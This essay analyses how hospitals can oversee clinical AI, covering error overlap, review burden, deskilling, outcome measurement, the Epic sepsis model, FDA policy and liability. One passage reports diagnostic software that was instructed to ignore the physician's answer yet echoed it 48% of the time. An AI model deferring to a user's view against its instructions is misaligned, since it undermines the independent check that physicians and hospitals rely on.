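If an AI misses 10% of 1,000 patients with a disease, it misses 100 people. If a physician reviews every case and misses 20 of those 100, 2% of the patients go undiagnosed. If the physician misses 60 of them, 6% do.

These two physicians could be equally accurate, each missing 200 of the 1,000 patients when working alone. The first physician's errors are spread evenly across the patients, so only 20 involve patients the AI also missed. The second tends to miss the same patients as the AI. A hospital that measured only the accuracy of its physicians and its software would not see the difference.

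Fewer misses also come at a price in false alarms. Add 9,000 people without the disease, and let the AI and the physician each wrongly flag 10% of them, independently of each other:

| Who decides | Missed, if errors fall evenly | Missed, if errors overlap | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 100 | 100 | 900 |
| Physician alone | 200 | 200 | 900 |
| Either can raise the alarm | 20 | 60 | 1,710 |
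| Both must agree | 280 | 240 | 90 |

Under these simple rules, a second reader can reduce misses or false alarms, but not both. Letting a physician dismiss the AI's flags moves the system towards the last row, where the pair misses more patients than either would alone. Case-by-case review protects against missed disease only if physicians look for disease the AI didn't flag and rarely dismiss correct flags.

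Amoei, Poenaru and Fraser (2026), in *Complementary Vulnerabilities*, argue that hospitals should measure how much physicians' errors overlap with a language model's before they adopt it. The errors can be expected to differ because physicians get tired and give too much weight to diagnoses they have seen recently, while models invent facts and may change their answer when the same information comes in a different order. Amoei and colleagues cite a comparison on 2,133 written cases in which physicians' errors differed from models' errors more than the models' errors differed from each other. On that evidence, a physician is a better check on a language model than a second language model is.

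But some cases are hard for everybody. Mammogram lesions that radiologists find difficult are also difficult for AI. In a 1986 experiment, researchers ran 27 independently written versions of a program through a million tests each, and the versions failed on the same tests much more often than expected by chance.

Amoei and colleagues propose measuring the overlap between physicians' and the model's errors by having physicians diagnose a set of the hospital's own cases without AI, running the model on the same cases, and counting the errors of each. In their invented example of 1,000 cases, only the physician is wrong in 80, only the model in 60, and both in 15, so the physician's error rate is 9.5% and the model's is 7.5%. If the errors were independent, both would be wrong in about 7 cases (9.5% × 7.5% of 1,000), roughly half the 15 in the example. They suggest rejecting a tool if the overlap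 is more than, for example, 1.2 times the figure for independent errors.

That threshold seems too strict. The model in the example is right in 80 of the 95 cases the physician got wrong, so it could still prevent many errors. The test would also need more data than most hospitals have. Amoei and colleagues calculate that a pair with independent errors would pass only 3% of audits with 1,000 cases and 60% of audits with 20,000.

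The number of disagreements may be more useful. In the example, the physician and the model disagree in at least 140 of the 1,000 cases, and somebody has to settle each one. Amoei and colleagues would send them to a second physician, who would need time to review about one case in seven. They know of no hospital that has published such a count for a language model on the hospital's own cases.

### Does reviewing take less time than doing the work?

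Radiologists in Agarwal and colleagues' experiment spent an average of 2.79 minutes on each patient. At that pace, forty patients take almost two hours. Seeing the AI's predictions made the radiologists about 4% slower, which would add four or five minutes to that time.

Language models haven't saved physicians much time either. In Goh and colleagues' trial, the median time per case was 519 seconds with GPT-4 and 565 without, and the difference could be due to chance. Across three studies pooled by Wang and colleagues, AI added 0.4 minutes on average, with a range from about 4 minutes faster to 5 minutes slower. In a later trial by Goh's group on treatment decisions, physicians with GPT-4 scored higher but took longer, according to *AI Consilium* (2026).

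Checking finished work is a somewhat different task from solving cases with help, as these physicians did. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Human-in-the-Loop Interactive Report Generation for Chronic Disease Adherence*, had three physicians review 24 AI-drafted reports for patients with chronic diseases. A physician normally needs at least 15 minutes to write one. The drafts were good enough that physicians changed only about 8% of the text, yet they rated the time saved at 4.79 on a scale where 5 meant no improvement over writing by hand. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to responsibility, since physicians who answer for a report feel they have to verify all of it. The pilot was tiny and relied on physicians' impressions rather than measured times, but it suggests that better drafts alone won't make review quick.

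The Swedish mammography trial saved radiologists' time by dropping the second reading of most mammograms. Other hospitals that want to save time probably also have to drop some readings or accept quicker, less thorough checks.

Alerts also take time and attention, and clinicians may leave them unresolved, as often happened at the Kenyan clinics before the coaching. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) report in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* that some physicians in Norway found the colonoscopy software's sound especially disturbing, and that false markings can be exhausting.

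More time doesn't help if the physician can't check the information. Zhang and colleagues' screen puts each drafted passage beside a chart of the patient's readings, so a physician can quickly see whether the text matches the data, but not whether the patient measured their blood pressure properly at home. Invented facts are also hard to check. Wang and colleagues found that language models improved the quality of clinical documents, but about 26–36% of the documents still had factual errors. A reviewer who reads only the document may be unable to notice them, and looking up every statement in the patient's record takes much of the time the software was supposed to save.

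### Loss of skill

Regular use of AI might also erode the skill that physicians need to review it. The best-known evidence is a 2025 colonoscopy study by Budzyń and colleagues, which Zhou (2025) reviews in detail in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*. Four Polish centers introduced polyp-detection software in late 2021 and then used it for some colonoscopies but not others, depending on the date. The researchers looked only at colonoscopies done without AI. Physicians found adenomas in 28.4% of 795 patients in the three months before the software arrived and in 22.4% of 648 patients in the three months after.

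The 19 physicians had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies, so inexperience doesn't explain the drop. It remained after adjustment for patients' age and sex. The later group had a higher share of men, who tend to have more adenomas, so that difference should have raised the rate.

Still, the study was observational, and something else may have changed over those months. Zhou notes that the study doesn't report how long physicians spent inspecting the bowel, which strongly affects how much they find, and that it isn't clear how patients ended up in the group without AI. In Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), Venet Osmani of Queen Mary University of London also cautions against attributing the drop to AI alone. The Hospitalist reports that the drop was larger at centers with higher starting rates. The researchers took this to mean that even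 skilled physicians are vulnerable, but an unusually high rate in one three-month period also tends to fall in the next by chance. The number of advanced adenomas (the growths most likely to become cancer) found per colonoscopy hardly changed.

Pedersen and colleagues' larger Norwegian trial did not find a loss. Thirteen physicians performed 5,013 colonoscopies before they had the software, while they used it and after it was taken away. The researchers measured the share of colonoscopies with at least one polyp of 5 millimeters or more.

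| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less experienced physicians | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Experienced physicians | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

After adjustment for differences between patients, neither group performed significantly better or worse afterwards than before. Experienced physicians' odds of finding a polyp could plausibly have changed by anything from a 24% drop to a 12% rise. The Polish estimate was a 31% drop, so the Norwegian trial makes a lasting loss of that size unlikely but does not rule out a smaller one.

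The two results may both be right. The Polish physicians were switching between colonoscopies with and without AI, while the Norwegians had stopped using it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss may fade after physicians stop using the software. That wouldn't reassure a hospital that uses AI every day, because its physicians would be more like those in Poland and would still need to cope when the system fails or misses something.

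Trainees may even benefit from AI. Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025) report in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* that physicians who learned colonoscopy with AI later performed better, but the study was retrospective and included only six physicians. None of this research measures whether physicians get worse at overruling AI, the skill that oversight needs most.

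### Better ways to review

Amoei and colleagues recommend that physicians record their own judgment before they see the AI's, which protects their independence. *Human-AI Co-reasoning for Clinical Diagnosis with Evidence-Integrated Language Agent* (2026) gives some support for this. Physicians in that study rarely abandoned a correct diagnosis for a wrong one, but they were more susceptible to wrong suggestions that appeared early.

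In Everett and colleagues' trial, physicians who answered before seeing the AI's output did no better overall than those who saw it first, and they scored about 9 percentage points lower on the final diagnosis and next steps. They also took about a minute longer per case.

Part of the problem was that the software received the physician's answer before giving its own. It had instructions to ignore that answer, but in a sample of cases, its list included all three of the physician's diagnoses 48% of the time, compared with 3% when it answered first. A hospital can keep the two opinions independent by giving the software only the patient's information and showing its answer after the physician has committed to one. The trial did not test that arrangement.

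Another approach is to focus physicians' time where it is likely to matter. Agarwal and colleagues used their results to work out who should read each X-ray, given the AI's prediction. The best choice was usually the radiologist alone or the AI alone, and seldom the two together. Pranav Rajpurkar, a coauthor of the study, has proposed a version of this for practice, according to *Third annual transplant AI symposium*. The AI would read the cases it is confident about, and physicians would read the rest, seeing the AI's prediction only when they were unsure.

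Sending physicians only the cases where the AI is uncertain would save time and avoid the harm that uncertain predictions do. But this proposal comes from an analysis of stored X-rays. It also assumes that the AI's confidence is a good guide to its accuracy, since no physician would see the cases where the AI is confident but wrong.

Amoei and colleagues would select cases for extra review based on specific risks as well as the model's confidence. These include unsupported citations, different answers to the same question, and patients who are very ill or have unusual symptoms. Physicians would still make their own judgment first in every case, so the design improves safety more than it saves time.

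A hospital could send physicians the cases the AI is uncertain about, plus a random sample of those it is confident about, and hide the AI's answer until they have recorded their own. The sample would reveal mistakes the AI makes when it is confident and show how often the physician and the AI are wrong about the same patients. It would also give physicians regular practice at working without AI, although nobody yet knows how much practice they need to keep their skills.

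## Whether patient outcomes can be measured well enough

A hospital that judges AI by patient outcomes has to notice when those outcomes get worse. It will notice a tool that injures several people in a week, but it may never notice one that makes care slightly worse for a great many patients, because each poor outcome looks like bad luck.

### How many patients it takes

Suppose 1.0% of patients come to serious harm under ordinary care, and a new AI tool raises this to 1.2%. Across 500,000 patients a year, that is 1,000 more people harmed. Researchers who want to detect the rise usually plan for 80% power, an 80% chance of finding it if it is real. They also usually choose a two-sided 5% test, which has a 5% chance of signaling a change in either direction when there is none. The number of patients they need in each group is:

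*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₂ − *p*₁)²

The 1.96 comes from the 5% test and the 0.84 from the 80% power. The terms in square brackets give the variation that chance alone produces, 0.0099 + 0.011856 = 0.021756. Multiplying this by 7.84, the square of 1.96 + 0.84, and dividing by 0.002² gives about 42,600 patients in each group, or 85,000 in all. The researchers would expect about 426 harmed patients in one group and 511 in the other.

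The squared difference at the bottom of the formula does most of the work, so large changes are far easier to detect than small ones:

| What changes | From | To | Patients needed in each group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of patients who set off an alert | 9% | 21% | 135 |
| Sensitivity | 90% | 80% | 196, all with the disease |
| Serious harm | 1.0% | 2.0% | 2,300 |
| Serious harm | 1.0% | 1.2% | 42,600 |
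| Serious harm | 0.10% | 0.12% | 431,000 |

A hospital that uses an AI tool on 10,000 patients a year could compare them with 10,000 from the year before. It would have a 27% chance of detecting a rise in the harm rate from 1.0% to 1.2%. The chance would reach 80% only if the rate rose to about 1.4%. Even if the hospital detected a rise, a bad flu season or a shortage of nurses could explain it equally well, because the comparison isn't randomized.

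Trials often randomly assign clinicians instead of patients, as both Kenyan trials did. This design requires more patients because patients of the same clinician tend to have similar results. If each clinician sees 400 patients and just 1% of the variation in harm comes from differences between clinicians, the trial needs about five times as many patients as one that assigns patients individually, or 213,000 in each group.

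Checking more often doesn't solve the problem. A hospital that runs a separate test at the 5% significance level every month has a 46% chance of at least one false alarm in a year. A stricter threshold would reduce false alarms but make the hospital even less likely to detect a real change.

A single hospital can detect a jump in alerts within days and a doubling of serious harm within months. It can also detect a large loss of sensitivity, but this is slow when the disease is rare. In the lung nodule example, where 1% of patients have cancer, finding 196 cancers would take nearly 20,000 scans, and someone would have to follow up the unflagged patients to find missed cancers. Almost no single hospital can detect a modest rise in serious harm.

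Some harms also take years to appear. The Swedish mammography trial had to wait two years for its main outcome, and any effect on deaths from breast cancer will take much longer to measure. If a developer updates its software every six months, a two-year result applies to a version that is four updates old.

### Epic's sepsis model

Because serious harms are rare and slow to appear, developers and hospitals mostly measure accuracy instead of patient outcomes. The best-known warning about this practice concerns a sepsis model from Epic Systems, the largest US supplier of electronic health records. Hundreds of hospitals had the model, which calculates a risk score from the patient's record and alerts staff when the score is high.

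Epic's documentation listed an AUC, or area under the curve, of 0.76 to 0.83 for its sepsis prediction model. The AUC is the probability that the model scores a random patient with sepsis above a random patient without it, so 0.5 is no better than chance. Andrew Wong and colleagues tested the model on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan and found an AUC of 0.63 (*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients*, 2021).

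At an alert threshold within Epic's recommended range, the company's sepsis model flagged 18% of all stays but only a third of the 2,552 with sepsis. About seven of every eight alerts were false. Clinicians most wanted help with patients they were about to miss, and the model did even worse at this. Of the 2,552, it flagged only 183 who hadn't received timely antibiotics.

Epic objected that the researchers hadn't tuned the model for the hospital, as it expects customers to do. The objection is fair about the size of the gap, but by making it, Epic also concedes that a hospital can't use the published figures to predict how well the model will work there.

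Part of the gap came from timing. Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, counted the model's predictions over whole hospital stays and got an AUC of 0.87. When they counted only predictions made before the patient met the criteria for sepsis, the AUC fell to 0.62. It was 0.53 for predictions made before clinicians ordered a blood culture, which they do when they suspect infection. Much of the model's apparent skill therefore came from records of what clinicians already suspected, so a correct AUC for whole stays doesn't show that the model's alerts are useful.

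The news site STAT reported in 2022 that Epic had overhauled the model. Epic adopted a more standard definition of when sepsis begins, made the score less dependent on clinicians' antibiotic orders, and recommended that hospitals train the model on their own patients' data before using it. These changes address the faults that the Michigan researchers found. But if each hospital trains its own version, a good result at one hospital is weaker evidence that the model will work at another, and every hospital has to validate its own version.

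A poor accuracy figure can mislead too. At MetroHealth in Cleveland, Tarabichi and colleagues (2022) tested a sepsis alert based on Epic's score in a randomized trial of 598 emergency patients. When staff and a pharmacist saw the alert, patients got antibiotics after a median of 2.3 hours instead of 3.0, and spent more of the next 28 days alive and out of the hospital (24.1 days versus 22.5). The trial was small, and the pharmacist may have mattered more than the score. Still, a hospital that rejected the model on its AUC alone could have rejected a tool that helped its patients. In the Kenyan trial that followed patients for 14 days, by contrast, judging the tool by clinicians' decisions could have overstated its benefit, because those decisions improved but patients' recovery didn't clearly improve.

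### When a good alarm looks false

When clinicians act on a model's correct prediction and prevent the illness, the prediction can look wrong in the records. Suppose a sepsis model flags 100 patients, 40 of whom would develop sepsis without treatment. Clinicians give antibiotics early and prevent 30 of those cases. The hospital's records show 10 cases among 100 alerts, so the model's positive predictive value appears to be 10% instead of 40%. An analyst who looked only at the records might recommend switching off the model, even though its alerts helped prevent 30 cases of sepsis.

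*When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam et al., 2025) shows that a model can harm patients and still look accurate. For example, if a model predicts that some cancer patients will die soon whatever the treatment, physicians may spare them aggressive treatment. The patients then die soon, including those whom treatment would have saved, so the prediction appears correct in the records.

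A hospital can avoid both mistakes by running the tool silently before launch, so that nobody acts on its scores. Once clinicians see the output, the hospital can avoid them only by having a comparison group. Penda had one because the tool ran silently for half of its clinicians. Many hospitals would hesitate to withhold sepsis alerts for half of their patients, although all of their patients go without the alerts until the hospital buys the tool.

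### Drift and small groups

The Epic model is also an example of performance drift. In early 2020, as Covid-19 spread, researchers counted its alerts at 24 US hospitals. The hospitals had 35% fewer patients than before, yet alerts rose by 43%, and the share of patients who triggered one rose from 9% to 21%. The University of Michigan turned its alerts off that April. By the calculation above, a hospital needs only about 135 patients from each period to detect a rise from 9% to 21%.

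A jump in alerts gives a hospital reason to investigate, but the count alone can't show whether the model has got worse. Many of those patients were gravely ill with a new infection, so some of the extra alerts were presumably warranted.

Researchers have since tried to make such warnings more specific. Subasri and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting and Remediating Harmful Data Shifts for the Responsible Deployment of Clinical AI Models*, used the records of 143,049 patients at seven Toronto hospitals to test a monitor for a model that predicts deaths. The monitor compares incoming patients' data with the model's training data, so it doesn't need to wait for patients' outcomes. It detected harmful shifts caused by changes in hospital type, patient mix and laboratory tests. Retraining the model whenever the monitor detected a shift improved its predictions during the pandemic. The researchers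 tested both the monitor and the retraining on stored records, and a hospital using the monitor would also need staff to decide how to respond to each warning.

Many hospitals don't test their predictive models on their own patients. *Current Use and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence and Predictive Models in US Hospitals* (Nong et al., 2025) analyzed a 2023 survey and found that 61% of hospitals with predictive models had tested their accuracy on local patients, and only 44% had tested them locally for bias. The survey relied on hospitals' own answers and couldn't show how good the tests were, so local testing is probably worse than these figures suggest.

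Checking small groups separately also makes harm to them much easier to detect. Suppose patients on beta-blockers make up 5% of a hospital's patients, and a tool doubles their risk of serious harm from 1% to 2% without changing anyone else's. The overall rate rises from 1.00% to 1.05%, and detecting that increase would take about 636,000 patients before the tool is introduced and as many after. If the hospital looks only at patients on beta-blockers, it needs 2,300 of them in each period, out of about 46,000 patients in all. Several hospitals could manage that together, but someone would first have to suspect that the tool harms patients on beta-blockers.

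### Who is supposed to measure?

Most guidance makes hospitals and physicians at least partly responsible for evaluating AI tools. The American Medical Association's *AI Tool Evaluation Guide* (2025, updated February 2026) tells physicians to find out which outcomes the developer measured and whether it tested the tool in real-world or prospective settings or only on old data. The guide advises them to inquire further if the developer reports only a single headline figure or no results for subgroups. It also asks them to establish whether the vendor, the hospital or both will track drift, review logs and collect feedback after the purchase.

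These are the right questions, and a hospital would have learned something useful by asking them about the Epic model. But the guide, like the AMA's 2024 disclosure list, sets no minimum standard for the answers.

ECRI, a nonprofit that studies patient safety, ranked the use of AI in diagnosis first among its concerns in its latest annual report. The American Hospital Association's *How to Safely Use AI for Diagnosis* lists ECRI's 14 recommendations. These include evaluating AI tools by their outcomes and costs, looking for disparities between groups of patients at every stage, training staff to report AI-related errors, and requiring staff to document when they use AI and how it affects the diagnosis. Without that documentation, nobody can later separate the patients whose care involved AI from the rest.

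*Medical Staff Oversight of Hospital Augmented Intelligence* (Gold, 2026) proposed the regular physician-led meetings on outcomes described earlier. The proposal went to a reference committee of the AMA's section for hospital medical staffs, but what happened to it next is unclear. It would become AMA policy only if the House of Delegates adopted it.

Such meetings would be poor at detecting a change in rates. A hospital with 10,000 AI-assisted patients a year would have about 192 to discuss each week. At a harm rate of 1.0%, about 1.9 of them would have come to serious harm, and at 1.2% about 2.3, a difference no committee could notice. But physicians who discuss individual patients might notice that two of those harmed were taking beta-blockers, and someone has to suspect such a pattern before a statistical monitor can be set up to check for it. Gold's resolution builds on the departmental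 meetings that hospitals already use to review care, so these discussions would add fairly little extra work if reviewers concentrated on patients who did badly.

Under existing AMA policy, hospitals also should not use AI that introduces risks they can't mitigate. Read strictly, this would stop small hospitals from using a sepsis model they can't monitor. That seems harsh if those hospitals also have the fewest specialists, and it is a reason to let someone else do the monitoring.

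### The FDA's consultation

The FDA has asked twice who that should be. Crowell & Moring's *FDA Seeks Input on Real-World Performance of AI-Enabled Medical Devices* explains that the first request for comments, on 30 September 2025, covered ways to measure how AI devices perform in the real world, including monitoring tools and what should trigger a reassessment. The second, on 18 August 2026, was the discussion paper mentioned earlier, on devices that use generative AI.

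The FDA may be unable to rely on ordinary testing for generative AI. Developers of older software could test a representative sample of its possible inputs and outputs, but generative AI may have too many for that to be practical, according to *FDA seeks feedback on framework for regulating GenAI devices* (Eglovitch, 2026).

Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) describes what the FDA is considering instead. Before approval, developers might test a device on benchmarks and then run it silently in a live clinic, without affecting care. Other devices might need a prospective clinical study. After approval, developers might repeat the benchmarks periodically, have clinicians review samples of the output, and watch for drift. The FDA also asks how to divide this work among manufacturers, clinicians, hospitals and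 professional societies, and how a manufacturer should detect changes that another company makes to the underlying language model.

One question in the paper is whether the FDA should sometimes accept more uncertainty about a device's benefits and risks at approval in exchange for stronger monitoring later. How well that exchange serves patients depends on what the monitoring can detect. Repeated benchmarks would catch a large drop in a model's accuracy but not a rise in serious harm from 1.0% to 1.2%. That rise would mean about 85 more people seriously harmed by the time 42,600 patients had used the device. The exchange makes more sense for tools whose errors show up quickly and do little damage.

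None of this is policy yet. The FDA's *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* page says that the paper is neither draft nor final guidance, and leaves open whether the agency would need new legal powers. The comment period closed on 19 October 2026, and RAPS's *GenAI* reports more than 500 comments.

*Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices* (Vaidya, 2026) reports that provider groups asked the FDA to make technology companies responsible for their devices' safety and performance, arguing that the makers are best equipped to evaluate them. Hospitals generally agree and say they have difficulty finding flaws in a black box, according to *Doctors want liability shield from AI mistakes* (Bettelheim, 2026).

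In its October comments, the American Medical Association called for risk-based oversight that protects patients and supports responsible innovation. Device makers also want risk-based oversight, but their trade group, AdvaMed, uses the idea mainly to limit new duties. Bettelheim reports that the group wants the FDA to keep its current approach to generative AI and avoid monitoring rules that add burdens regardless of a product's risk.

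Device makers had made their case in more detail in reply to the FDA's first request. RAPS's *Industry groups urge FDA to use existing controls to monitor AI-assisted devices* reports that AdvaMed, the Medical Device Manufacturers Association and the endoscope maker Olympus all pointed to quality rules that already apply to every device. Manufacturers have to handle complaints, correct faulty products and use what they learn from the market, and Olympus said manufacturers already study device logs. In comments quoted by MedTech Dive, AdvaMed warned that duplicate or prescriptive requirements could undermine "both patient safety and innovation." It has also questioned proposals for independent laboratories to check performance over time, citing cost, data security and intellectual property, according to 24x7's *AdvaMed Unveils AI Policy Roadmap to Guide Medtech Regulation and Innovation*.

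The device makers are right that one monitoring rule for every product would be wasteful. Software that measures a nodule doesn't need the same surveillance as an agent that adjusts medication. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) sensibly warns that sharp boundaries between risk categories would encourage companies to design around the boundaries instead of the risk. It accepts that monitoring after approval is one of the requirements that should grow with risk.

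Complaints are a weak way to find harm to patients. Hospitals complain when a device crashes or does something obviously wrong. When an AI tool misses a faint nodule and the patient's cancer appears two years later, the radiologist probably missed it too, and nobody has a reason to suspect the software. The American Hospital Association told the FDA that the agency's reporting system has categories for malfunction, injury and death but no details on risks specific to AI, such as drift. Device logs are better because they can show a jump in alerts or an unusual set of patients, but they don't record what happened to the patients afterwards.

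Hospitals have that information, and developers have enough patients across the hospitals that use their tools. Twenty hospitals that each used a tool on 10,000 patients a year would together reach 42,600 patients in about 11 weeks. AMIA, the association for medical informatics, asked the FDA to support such data sharing across institutions, along with measures of clinical outcomes and safety as well as accuracy (summarized in AMIA's *Washington Download*, 2025). Pooled results would still need a comparison group, and they would hide a failure at one hospital with an unusual scanner. Each hospital would therefore have to keep checking local accuracy, which it has enough patients to do.

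### Do outcome data arrive too late?

Supporters of understanding-focused standards can cite nearly all of these problems with outcome data. If results come years late, describe an old version of the AI and miss small groups of patients, then the physician at the bedside seems to be the only safeguard that works today. That is true for the first patient who differs from everyone in the tests, such as the woman with sepsis, who couldn't have waited for a study of patients on beta-blockers.

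As a general reply, though, it holds only if understanding works where outcome data fail, and there is little evidence that it does. In the experiments described earlier, explanations did little to help physicians reject wrong advice. Physicians are also less able than hospitals to notice a gradual rise in harm. If the rate of harm rose from 1.0% to 1.2%, a physician who treats 400 patients a year would see an average of 4.8 patients harmed each year instead of 4.

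The reply also omits data that are available early. A hospital can compare a tool's scores with its own patients' outcomes before anyone acts on the scores, and afterwards it can monitor the alerts and the incoming data. The Michigan researchers used ten months of records to show that Epic's model performed poorly, and they didn't need to follow its reasoning in any particular patient. A hospital can run the same test before launch.

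Understanding how a tool works helps most in deciding what to measure, as with the pneumonia network that ranked patients with asthma as lower-risk. Someone who knows that a sepsis score depends on antibiotic orders will think to test it on the hours before clinicians order antibiotics. A few specialists can do this once for each version of a tool, so the physician at the bedside doesn't have to.

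Some tools can cause serious harm that develops slowly and without any early sign, such as software that adjusts treatment for a chronic disease over several years. Outcome data for these tools will come too late for many patients, and an on-screen explanation wouldn't make the data come sooner. A hospital has better reason to start with few patients, introduce the tool at random to create a comparison group, and keep physicians checking each decision until the first results are in than to rely on explanations.

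## Who is liable when physician and AI get it wrong

A patient might be injured by a lung biopsy because the chest tool marked a harmless spot as cancer and the radiologist agreed. Another might have a real cancer that the tool marks but the radiologist dismisses. Either patient could sue the radiologist or the hospital for negligence, and the developer for selling a defective product. American courts have decided few cases like these, so lawyers mostly have to guess how judges will apply existing rules for drugs, devices and human colleagues.

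### Negligence

To win a negligence claim, a patient must show that the physician fell below the standard of care and that this caused the injury. A wrong diagnosis alone isn't enough. A radiologist who mistook a faint cancer for a harmless spot wasn't negligent if a competent radiologist could have made the same mistake, whether or not they used AI.

Following an AI's recommendation is not a defense in itself, because the court judges what the physician did. *Potential Liability for Physicians Using Artificial Intelligence* (Price, Gerke and Cohen, 2019) analyzes how liability depends on whether the AI's advice matches standard care, whether it is correct, and whether the physician follows it. Suppose the usual dose of a drug is 10 mg and the AI recommends 50 mg. A physician who gives 50 mg and harms the patient is probably liable, even if the AI is usually right, while one who gives the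 usual 10 mg is probably safe, even if 50 mg would have saved the patient. A physician who wants to avoid liability will therefore use AI to confirm what they would have done anyway, which loses much of its benefit.

Once most competent physicians use an AI tool, a physician needs a reason to override it or to work without it. In 2024, the AMA already listed liability for the "non-use" of AI among the issues it wanted states to address.

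A hospital is usually liable for the negligence of its employees, though many American physicians are independent contractors. The hospital can also be negligent itself, for example if it buys a tool without checking it or ignores signs of performance drift. Requiring physicians to use a tool strengthens the claim that the hospital itself was negligent, because it made a choice that would otherwise have been theirs. Even then, a physician who accepted an obviously wrong output may still be liable.

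### Defective products

A product can be defective because of its design, a manufacturing fault or inadequate warnings. A patient suing over AI would most naturally claim a design defect, but in many states the patient must show that the developer could reasonably have designed the product differently. For the chest tool, that means paying an expert to show that another version would have caught this cancer without making worse mistakes elsewhere. Glenn Cohen of Harvard Law School told Medical Brief that patients could struggle to show this, to find out how the product works, or to prove that the AI caused the bad outcome. In some states, it isn't settled whether software counts as a product.

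Claims that a developer failed to warn of a risk are easier to argue, but the usual rule favors developers. Makers of drugs and medical devices generally satisfy their duty to warn by warning the physician, who is supposed to tell the patient what matters. If a developer tells radiologists that its tool performs poorly after chest surgery, the tool becomes safer to use, and a radiologist who missed that line in the manual will find it much harder to blame the developer.

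Federal approval also protects some developers. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), the US Supreme Court blocked many state-law claims over devices that passed the FDA's most demanding review. Most AI devices reached the market by the easier equivalence route, so their developers usually can't rely on that ruling.

### The Alabama heart-screening case

Bettelheim describes *Sampson v. HeartWise Health Systems*, a 2023 Alabama Supreme Court decision in a wrongful death case involving a screening tool for heart abnormalities. The developer escaped liability because its licensing agreement left final medical decisions to doctors.

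The case is a weak precedent because it binds only Alabama's courts and depended on one contract. But any developer can put the same sentence in its own license, and patients never see the license, so they have no chance to object. Martin Hilbert, who studies algorithms and society at the University of California, Davis, told Bettelheim that courts around the country are concluding that companies that design, train and deploy AI bear responsibility for what it does. That may be right about AI in general, but the Alabama developer avoided responsibility.

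### What mock jurors decided

Most malpractice claims that pay anything end in a settlement, and the amount depends partly on what lawyers expect a jury to do. Bernstein and colleagues tested this in *Randomized Study of the Impact of AI on Perceived Legal Liability for Radiologists* (2025). They asked 1,334 US adults to read about a radiologist whom a patient was suing for missing either a brain bleed or a lung cancer. The radiologist had worked without AI, with an AI that also missed the problem, or with an AI that found it. These are the approximate shares who sided with the patient:

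| | Brain bleed | Lung cancer |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 56% | 65% |
| AI also missed it | 50% | 64% |
| AI found it, radiologist disagreed | 73% | 79% |

Radiologists who had disagreed with a correct AI fared clearly worse than those who had used none. An AI that made the same mistake gave radiologists little protection, and the small differences between the first two rows could easily be due to chance. These results suggest that a radiologist who starts using AI takes on a new legal risk and gets almost no protection in return.

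Some participants also learned how often the AI was wrong. In the brain-bleed version, telling them about its false alarms lowered support for the patient to about half, even though the AI had found the bleed. The effect was weaker in the cancer version.

Participants read a short summary and answered alone, whereas real jurors hear expert witnesses, receive instructions from a judge and deliberate together. A good defense expert might explain false alarms better than a sentence in a survey, or might confuse the jurors. The direction of the result is still believable, because a cancer marked on a screen is very clear evidence.

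*When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer, 2021) found that mock jurors were more lenient toward physicians who accepted an AI's advice to give standard care than toward those who rejected it. Rejecting advice to give nonstandard care brought no similar protection, although a physician relying on Price and his coauthors' reading of the law would have expected some.

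In the lung nodule example, the tool flagged 108 of every 1,000 patients, and the radiologist dismissed 92 of those flags. Of the 92 patients, 90 had no cancer and 2 did. Only the 2 missed cancers could lead to a lawsuit, so a radiologist worried about being sued could recommend follow-up for everyone the tool flags, and 90 more healthy people would get scans or biopsies. A radiologist's best defense for dismissing a flag is the tool's record, because 11 of every 12 of its flags are false. The radiologist can use that record in court only if somebody has measured it and the developer or hospital will hand it over.

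### What the AMA proposes

The American Medical Association (AMA) published its liability framework on 29 October 2026 (Muoio). The framework gives physicians, developers and the organizations that deploy clinical AI distinct responsibilities for preventing harm. Vaidya (2026) reports in *AI vendors, health systems join physicians in liability for clinical AI* that the AMA divided responsibility this way because it thinks it unfair to rely on physicians to stop every harmful error when other people make many of the choices about how a tool is built and used.

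*AMA lays out who should be liable when clinical AI harms patients* (Bruce, 2026) reports that the framework also targets vendor indemnification clauses, in which the customer promises to cover the vendor's losses if a patient sues. Suppose a jury awards a patient $1 million and finds the developer 70% at fault and the hospital 30%. If the hospital has signed a broad indemnity and the courts enforce it, the hospital must also cover the developer's $700,000. The patient gets the same money, but the developer loses nothing and has less reason to fix the fault. The AMA is right to target these clauses, because a law that divides liability will achieve little if contracts can undo the division.

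In November the AMA turned to legislation. Bettelheim reports a policy with four main demands:

- Federal and state laws should protect physicians from liability when an AI product injures a patient although the physician used it as intended.
- Hospitals, health systems, insurers and technology vendors should be responsible when they require a specific product and its use leads to harmful errors.
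- AI companies should have to carry adequate liability insurance.
- They should also have to disclose their products' limitations and performance data.

In one of the AMA's examples, an AI makes a plausible treatment recommendation from incomplete laboratory results or an outdated diagnosis, and the physician may be unable to verify those inputs. The AMA wants a patient harmed this way to have a claim against the manufacturer or vendor, and possibly against a health system that required the tool, instead of a malpractice claim against the physician.

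Apparently as early as 2019, AMA policy stated that whoever mandates the use of AI "must be assigned all applicable liability," according to Nashville Medical News. The policy also stated that developers of autonomous AI are best placed to manage liability for system failures and misdiagnoses, and must accept it. Protecting physicians who use ordinary decision support as intended goes much further, because in those cases a physician still makes the decision.

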